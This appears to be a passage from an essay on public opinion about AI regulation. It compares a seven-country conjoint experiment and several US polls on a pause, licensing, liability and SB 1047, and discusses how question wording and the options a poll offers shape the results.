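The most recent evidence on AI comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Participants judged invented policies that differed in several features at once, which let researchers separate the effect of each feature. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international to national rules. The preference for safety held in every country, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies to government authority, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference between the two.

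The study covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not the release of frontier models. People who prefer a government authority may also differ on whether it should require a licence, a ceiling on compute or just a completed form.

In the seven countries, people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but trust in technology companies made no significant difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that the effect of trust in industry depended on whether the analysis accounted for perceived risk. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that a code is more likely to weaken demand for law by making AI seem safer than by making companies seem trustworthy.

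Polls on the missing options are older, and their sponsors often had a position on the issue. The pollster YouGov and Monmouth University asked about a pause and a federal agency in early 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research group, then asked about a pause again with different wording. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation polled registered voters in 2024. During the debate over California's SB 1047 that year, the AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter regulation, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, each ran polls. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, ran one in 2025.

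| Option | Poll | Sample | What the question described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | A six-month pause, with mention of the technology leaders who had asked for it | 69% for |
| Pause | Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | 2,444 US adults | A pause, with mention of opposition too | 51% for, 25% against |
| Licensing or approval | Monmouth, January to February 2023 | 805 US adults | A federal agency that regulates AI much as drug regulators approve medicines | 55% for, 41% against |
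| Approval before use | University of Maryland, February 2024 | 3,610 US registered voters | A government test for AI that makes important decisions about people | 81% for |
| Liability | AI Policy Institute, August 2024 | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer took too little care | 70% for, 13% against |
| Liability | California Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | Californians | A new state agency, large fines for small start-ups, and companies leaving | 28% for, 46% against |
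| Prohibition with a condition | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% for |

These results suggest that the codes leave out options that many Americans would accept. None of the poll questions mentions a licence by name, and Monmouth's only comes close. All the polls predate the events of 2026, which may have moved opinion in either direction.

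### Why a large majority can mean little

People can agree with a pollster without knowing the subject or facing any consequences. In an experiment around 1980, about a third of the people interviewed in Cincinnati gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist. People who have never thought about AI liability can also answer a question about it, often by reacting to one familiar word. They may abandon that view once they hear what they would have to give up.

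The Maryland researchers dealt with part of this problem by giving people a short briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for a decision, so their 81% is better evidence of a considered view than the other figures. But the question concerned systems that make decisions about people, in areas such as health care, and support for testing such systems may not extend to a general-purpose chatbot.

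Support for SB 1047 differed by 42 points between the two Californian polls. One mentioned catastrophic harm and careless developers, and the other mentioned bureaucracy and start-ups, although the bill was mainly about the most expensive models. The results suggest that Californians wanted to avoid catastrophes and disliked fining small companies, but such a large wording effect makes it hard to say what they thought of the bill itself.

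A pollster also chooses the options, much as the proposer does in the model of school budgets. Neither Californian poll asked people to choose between SB 1047 and a law that required only disclosure, though the state made roughly that choice over the following year. Someone who favoured SB 1047 over nothing might have been just as happy with SB 53, or might have thought it a poor substitute, and we can't tell which from the polls.

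The experiments on voluntary rules have the same limitation, because their questions mention the stricter law. They can detect whether a promise makes people want a law less, but not whether it stops people from thinking of the law at all, which is the effect Bachrach and Baratz had in mind. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask what the government should do about AI before listing any options, and repeat the question after companies announce a new code. If fewer people then mentioned liability unprompted, while just as many supported it when asked, the code would have changed which options people think of without changing their preferences.
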